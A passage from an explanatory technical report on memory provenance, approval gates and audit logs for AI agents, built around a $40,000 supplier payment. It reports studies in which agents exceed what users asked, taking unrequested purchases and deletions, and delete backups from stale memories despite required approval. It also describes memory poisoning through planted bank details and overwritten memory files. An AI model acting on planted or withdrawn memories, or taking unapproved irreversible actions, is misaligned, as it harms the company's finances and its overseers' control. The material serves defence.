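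OpenClaw records which sessions a memory came from, but a missing record never blocks recall or changes the search results. It only limits what an operator can later find and delete, and the software reports the gap. The records are mainly used for deletion, for instance when an employee leaves or someone invokes their rights under European data protection law, so blocking recall wouldn't help.

OpenClaw also has a general principle that memory failures must never block a reply. Every memory step before a reply has a time limit or a fallback, so a fault makes the answer less informed but doesn't prevent it. The principle suits conversation because an employee who gets a poor answer can ask again. It would be dangerous for payments, and OpenClaw doesn't propose it for them.

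*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an Internet-Draft, extends a signed record of what an agent did. One optional field, which applies to an action rather than a single memory, states that the agent made its decision without relying on any quarantined memory. Someone with access to the memory system can recompute the value and report a false claim. Others can't check the claim, so for them the field is only informational.

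To recompute the answer, a reader also needs a reference to the state of the memory at the time, and that reference is optional too. An agent's operator could therefore include the favourable claim and leave out the reference needed to check it. Rampalli warns that such a claim isn't proof and that its presence shouldn't make the reader trust the record more. This is adequate for an investigation after the event, but a gate that relied on the field before a transfer would have to require both entries and recompute the result itself.

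The Model Context Protocol's tool hints are optional but have cautious defaults. In the 2025 versions of the specification, a tool without hints is assumed to be able to change things, destroy data and reach outside systems. A supplier who forgets the hints therefore causes extra confirmation requests rather than an unchecked deletion. But a single false "read-only" hint can let a deletion through unchecked.

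### Blocking recall and blocking action

Singh's system withholds a doubtful memory from the agent, while PPMF returns it but blocks the payment. PPMF's approach is usually better for a purchasing assistant, because an assistant that can't see Harlow's number can't show it to an employee, notice that it conflicts with the accounting system, or explain why the payment has to wait.

Unrestricted recall is also risky, because a planted sentence can influence a model's answers even when a gate blocks the model's actions. OpenClaw has a useful compromise for memories it classes as untrusted. It never adds them to the prompt automatically and never promotes them to the curated files that the agent loads at the start of each session. The agent can still find them by searching deliberately, and the results label them as untrusted.

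A company could apply the same idea to a payee record of unknown source.

| Use of the record | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The assistant begins an unrelated task | Leave the record out of the prompt |
| An employee asks what the assistant remembers about Harlow | Show the record and say that its source is unknown |
| The assistant prepares a draft payment | Use the number and mark it for checking |
| The assistant proposes a $40,000 transfer | Hold the transfer |
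| The record warns against an account | Let the warning hold a transfer |

The last row treats records of unknown source like those with low confidence scores, so they may add a check but not remove one.

PPMF is stricter than this table about reading. Even searching or viewing a web page requires a memory with a level of at least EXTERNAL, and UNKNOWN ranks below that. Taken literally, the rule stops the assistant from looking up Harlow's opening hours at a web address whose source is unknown. PPMF asked for no extra confirmations in the 150 cases Xu and colleagues used to test ordinary recall, continued navigation and reuse of preferences, but they designed those cases to measure everyday use, not the effect of missing sources. A company with many old records would probably want to relax the requirement for reading and keep it for everything else.

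### Memories older than the source field

Developers are most tempted to enter a false default when they first add the source field. A required column added to an existing database table needs a value for every row already there. A default of "user" would attribute the assistant's entire history to the user, including anything a fraudster had planted.

OpenClaw avoided this by storing origins in a new table, where old memories have no entry. According to OpenClaw, importing past sessions records the origins of new memories but doesn't fill in those of older ones. Before a deletion, the software lists the promoted memories without a recorded origin, and the operator has to inspect them separately. A memory can therefore lack a recorded source even if the source column forbids blanks, because the memory may have no row in the table.

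OpenClaw lets notes that people write into the memory files by hand become long-term memories without further proof of who wrote them, because any program that can edit the files already controls the agent's workspace. This is reasonable for preferences but too lax for bank details, since Cisco's attack on Claude Code worked by overwriting files of this kind. A payment gate should treat the source of an account number in these notes as unknown unless the platform recorded who entered it.

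For the 200 payees, the company should mark every old record "unknown, saved before source tracking" and from then on reject any new record with a blank source field, so the number of records without a known source can only fall. Software can recover some sources by searching saved conversations and documents for the same account number, since a long number is likely to have survived rewriting. If it finds the number in both the accounting system and a web page, it should list both rather than choose between them. A language model's guess from the wording shouldn't count as a recovered source, because planted memories are often worded like the user's own.

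The company can leave all 200 supplier records as they are and hold the next payment to each supplier until it has phoned them, so it doesn't call suppliers it no longer uses. If only 120 send another invoice, it makes 120 calls. It would make sense to make earlier calls to the suppliers who send the largest invoices, because a held payment is most awkward when a large bill is due the same day.

The minimum rule for merged memories also applies to old records. If the assistant merges an old account number with a note from this week, the number stays marked unknown until someone checks it, even though the merged record has a recent date.

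## Confirming, correcting and withdrawing a remembered fact

When the gate holds the $40,000 payment, the company still owes Harlow the money. It can release the payment if a person approves it or independent sources confirm the account number, or it can take a smaller, reversible step. It also needs a way to withdraw the account number if it turns out to be wrong or out of date.

### Approving one payment

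In Louck's system, a user's approval covers one exact action. When the finance manager approves the transfer, the software creates a token that contains

(tool, value, amount, nonce, timestamp).

The value is the account number, and the nonce is a number the software uses only once. Just before the transfer, the gate compares the proposed call with the token, and if they match, it marks the token as used.

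The account number in the token stops anyone from switching the payee after the manager approves. The amount keeps an approval for $4,000 from releasing $40,000, and the nonce stops the assistant from using one approval twice. The timestamp lets the company reject old approvals.

PPMF's confirmations can last longer. The finance manager's confirmation of 14 May covers payments of up to $40,000 to the account until 31 May, so if the assistant processed the same invoice twice in that time, the gate would allow both transfers. The company could avoid this by keeping a reusable confirmation that the account belongs to Harlow and a separate single-use approval for each invoice. The reusable confirmation would save a phone call every month, and a mistake would affect only one payment.

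A token doesn't prevent the fraud if a fraudster has deceived the manager. Her approval is genuine, unlike a forged confirmation, so the token will release the money to the account she approved. When she phones to check, she should use a number the company had before the new bank details arrived.

### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% isn't alarming by itself.

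An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands blocked to 89.6%.

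Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking their own projects. A finance manager responsible for the company's money would presumably be more careful, but even if she caught half of all fraudulent payees, the other half would still be paid. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it can't replace her, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

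Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

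| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, which could pass actions to the user | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them. The group's 66.8% rate isn't strictly comparable with the other rates, because these participants saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. No real money was at stake, and some of the actions looked helpful. Still, participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a company can't rely on employees to notice that they are approving too much.

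The wording of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

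Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action is reversible, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. So if the finance manager has approved ten Harlow invoices, the company should still ask her about the eleventh.

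Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. The payment form could offer "not yet", which leaves the account number unchanged, and "wrong account", which withdraws it. It could also leave out the last four digits and ask the manager to enter the ones Harlow read out over the phone. The manager couldn't do that by reflex. None of these studies tested such a form.

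### Independent sources

Software can sometimes confirm the account number without asking anyone, if enough independent sources agree on it. Two copies of one web page count as a single source, because any error or lie in the original will also be in the copy. Under Louck's rule, the web page doesn't count at all, because only trusted sources can support a payment and a web page isn't a trusted source.

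Louck treats two trusted sources as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate organizations or administrative units, and don't get their data from the same place. The company's accounting system and a confirmation from Harlow's bank would be independent. The accounting system and a payment program that imports its supplier list would not, because the program would import any false entry in that list.

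Louck varied how many independent sources an action needed and how many were available. The table shows whether legitimate actions went ahead without a user's approval.

| Sources required | 1 available | 2 available | 3 available | 4 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes |

The pattern follows from the rule, so the table mainly confirms that the software applies it. None of the 18 attacks in this test succeeded at any setting, even when one source was enough. This doesn't show that relying on one source is safe, because no trusted source backed the attackers.

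In another test, Louck let the attacker take over trusted sources while the gate required two sources. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When the two compromised sources shared an owner or a data supply, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the software only counted sources, but none did if it detected the connection. Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two.

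When Louck switched corroboration off, attacks still failed, but the task completion rate fell from 96% to 77%. Corroboration therefore lets agents complete more legitimate work. How much more depends on the benchmark, which included cases where trusted sources confirmed legitimate outside information. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often companies have two independent sources for a routine action.

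Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments and other irreversible actions, and new approval from the user for the most serious actions. An agent will rarely have three independent sources for a small supplier's bank account, so the finance manager will probably have to make the phone call for Harlow's invoice.

### Taking a reversible step instead

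The assistant can often do most of the work without taking the irreversible step.

| Held action | Reversible substitute | When it becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Harlow's invoice | Draft or schedule the payment | When the bank sends it |
| Email a contract to a remembered address | Save a draft | When someone sends it |
| Delete old contracts | Back them up before deleting them | When the backup expires |

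It is safer to let a scheduled payment lapse unless someone approves it than to send it unless someone cancels. If the bank sends the money on Friday by default and nobody reviews the payment before then, the wait has only delayed any mistake. The gate should also check the account number again on Friday, because someone may have withdrawn that number since Monday.

A backup is useful only if the company can restore it and the assistant can't delete it. If the assistant has wrongly concluded that Harlow's contracts are worthless, it may conclude the same about the copies and delete them too.

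If no substitute can complete the task, the company may be able to reduce its risk by first sending Harlow $1 and asking a known contact whether it arrived. If the account is wrong, the company may lose the $1 but not the other $39,999.

### Correct links to outdated records

A fact can go out of date even though its source link is still correct. Harlow has changed banks, but the link still leads to a genuine record from March, so someone has to open that record and look for a newer one.

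*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how agents check memories when they can't check them all. An agent inherited six one-line memories and could open the source records of only two before making a business decision. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and should not be used again. A later record had lifted the ban, but nobody had updated the memory. If the agent opened that memory's source, it received both the old record and its replacement, so one check was enough to find the correction.

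The agents opened that memory's source to check it in only 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a repeat. When the researcher removed the ban from the memory's text, these figures rose to 66.9% and 72.9%, so the agents seem to have checked the memory less when it stated a firm limit. When the ban was out of date, they followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the repeat. The figure was also 74.7% in a purchasing scenario, where the memory ruled out a cheap supplier because of unreliable deliveries.

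The agents had little trouble using the correction once they saw it. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the right source, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The six models in this run included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same change helped all ten models in a later test with other developers' systems.

Giving the agents more checks also helped.

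| Sources the agent could open, out of six | Episodes in which it opened the relevant one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 88.7% |

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no clear difference. Three sources had changed, and the dates didn't show which change mattered. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit one of the available options raised the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But the outdated memory was one of those memories, so the instruction might not help an agent find an outdated account number.

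Nakayashiki created the outdated memories, so the experiment doesn't show how often real memories go out of date. The agents were also too cautious, avoiding something that was allowed again, which usually does less harm than sending $40,000 to the wrong account.

For payments, the company can choose what to check instead of leaving that choice to the agent. Nakayashiki could redirect a check only because he knew which memory mattered. A payment gate has already identified the record that supplied the account number, so it can open that record's source before every transfer and look for a replacement.

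### Withdrawn memories that agents still use

When someone corrects a fact, many memory systems keep the old version as history and mark it as no longer valid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this mark keeps the old version from reaching the agent.

The researchers gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. One old policy let a single employee transfer up to $1,000,000. They tested nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination. In one version, they stored the two policies directly in each system's own format. In the other, they supplied plain text describing the change, and the system had to detect that the old policy no longer applied.

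| System | Old policy stored directly | Change described in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it and ranked it first | Marked the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default setting | Withheld it | Never marked it |
| Mem0, filter switched off | Returned it and ranked it first | Never marked it |
| LangMem | Deleted it | Never marked it |
| Cognee | Deleted it | Never marked it |
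| Zep | Couldn't be tested this way | Marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |

In the direct version, agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with the changed Mem0 setting. Only Graphiti behaved this way by default, so the combined figure of 43.1% doesn't apply to memory systems in general. The plain-text results are more worrying for ordinary use because no system reliably detected the change.

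The agents saw the text of the two policies but not the marks, so telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. A filter that removed marked records before the agents read them lowered it to zero across all 1,620 trials. Checking the source wouldn't have helped, because the old policy did come from the company.

The rates varied greatly between scenarios. In the million-dollar transfer, where the prompt also forbade the action, agents went ahead in 7 of 180 trials. In a scenario where the old policy said to delete all backups after a suspected breach, agents deleted them in 83 of 180 trials, even though the prompt required written approval. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the prompt to protect its backups.

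Filtering out the withdrawn record doesn't remove notes an agent has already written because of it. Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had made the unsafe choice and saved a note of its decision to Graphiti. When they stored the note directly, the next agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on, because nothing marked the note as withdrawn. When Graphiti's own software processed the notes, it kept only 43 of 358, and the next agent acted unsafely in 7.5% of runs. Similarly, a note such as "paid Harlow at the account ending 4417" could keep the old account number in use after the company had withdrawn the original record.

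A second agent that reads the same memory isn't an independent check either. In another test, a reviewing agent answered a separate question about the policy without seeing the first agent's proposal. The first agent chose the unsafe action in 354 runs, and the reviewer chose it too in 341 of them. The first agent's saved note explains only part of this agreement, since the reviewer still agreed 81.7% of the time when there was no note.

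Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved facts and withholds the older one when two conflict. When the records had no dates, an early version used their order in the search results to guess which was older. With one system, this made it keep the old policy and hide the current one, and the unsafe rate rose from zero to 100%. The final version keeps both facts when it can't date them and reports the conflict. If the assistant finds two undated account numbers for Harlow, it should hold the payment and show the manager both.

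### Deleting everything that came from a source

When a remembered account number used to be correct, it is enough to give the record an end date. If the company discovers that a web page was forged, or the law requires it to erase someone's data, it also has to remove whatever the assistant derived from that page or data. This takes a lot of work, as shown by OpenClaw's plan for a "memory forget" command, which the project accepted in August 2026.

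1. The operator selects the sessions to forget, for instance by session number, participant or email source. A trial run can list everything the command would delete without changing anything.
2. The software uses the recorded origins to find every memory derived from those sessions, including memories that it later merged with others.
3. It deletes each of these memories whole, even if other sessions also contributed to it.
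4. It removes exact copies of the source text from other memory files, and clears the search index, temporary recall data and memory backups.
5. It records the session as forgotten, so that a later import or rebuilding of the index can't bring the content back.

Deleting an entire mixed memory loses some good information. If a memory combined the forged account number with an employee's instruction to pay Harlow on Fridays, deleting it would remove both. Asking a language model to remove only the part from the web page might leave some of that part behind, reworded. OpenClaw's operator can instead run consolidation again, which rebuilds whatever the remaining sessions support.

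The command doesn't delete session transcripts, which belong to another part of the software. It also leaves in place memory files that the agent edited directly, because OpenClaw records which session changed the file but not which lines. It lists these files for someone to inspect. It can't find diary text that a model has paraphrased, and it doesn't search other agents' databases. If a second assistant had copied Harlow's account number, the company would have to run the command on that assistant's database too.

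The record that marks a session as forgotten contains the session's number, the reason and the time, but none of its content. This is a sensible compromise, since the software needs some record of the deletion to prevent a re-import.

### Tracing past actions

Deleting a false account number doesn't recover money that the assistant has already sent. To find those payments, the company needs a log that links each action to the memories the assistant used. The table shows what the log might hold for Harlow's invoice.

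| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Transfer of $40,000, with the full account number |
| Time and result | 20 May, 11:15, completed, with the bank's reference |
| Memory behind the account number | Record number and version |
| Source of that memory at the time | Trusted tool, with a link to the saved original |
| Other memories in the prompt | Their record numbers and versions |
| Approval | Finance manager, token for this payment |
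| Gate's decision | Allowed, with the version of the rules |

The version numbers matter because the assistant may later rewrite the record. Without them, an investigator might see a corrected account number and conclude that the payment had used it.

Suppose the company withdraws record *w*. Let *D*(*w*) be the set containing *w* and every record derived from it, and let *U*(*a*) be the records that action *a* used. The company needs to review every action for which

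*U*(*a*) ∩ *D*(*w*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that the two sets share at least one record. If *U*(*a*) includes only the memories that supplied the account number and other details, the search gives a short list of the likeliest mistakes. If it includes everything in the prompt, the list is longer, but it also covers cases where a false memory influenced the decision to pay without supplying the account number.

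The company should run this search before it purges the source, because OpenClaw's command deletes the forgotten sessions' origin entries, which connect a web page to the memories derived from it. The trial run's report can provide a list of affected memories to compare with the action log. The log should refer to memories by number where possible, because copying their full text would preserve what the company was trying to erase.

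The log also has to show whether anyone has changed it. Louck's system records every memory write, every increase in a memory's authority and every decision by the gate in a hash chain. For each new entry *eₙ*, it computes

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*),

where *H* is a hash function and *hₙ₋₁* is the hash from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. Like a signature, the chain doesn't show that an entry is true.

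In Louck's tests, turning the log off didn't change how often attacks succeeded or how many tasks were completed, because the log doesn't block anything, but it does save time after a mistake. If the company learns on 21 May that the account belonged to a fraudster, it can find the previous day's transfer and ask the bank to recall it, perhaps before the fraudster has moved the money.
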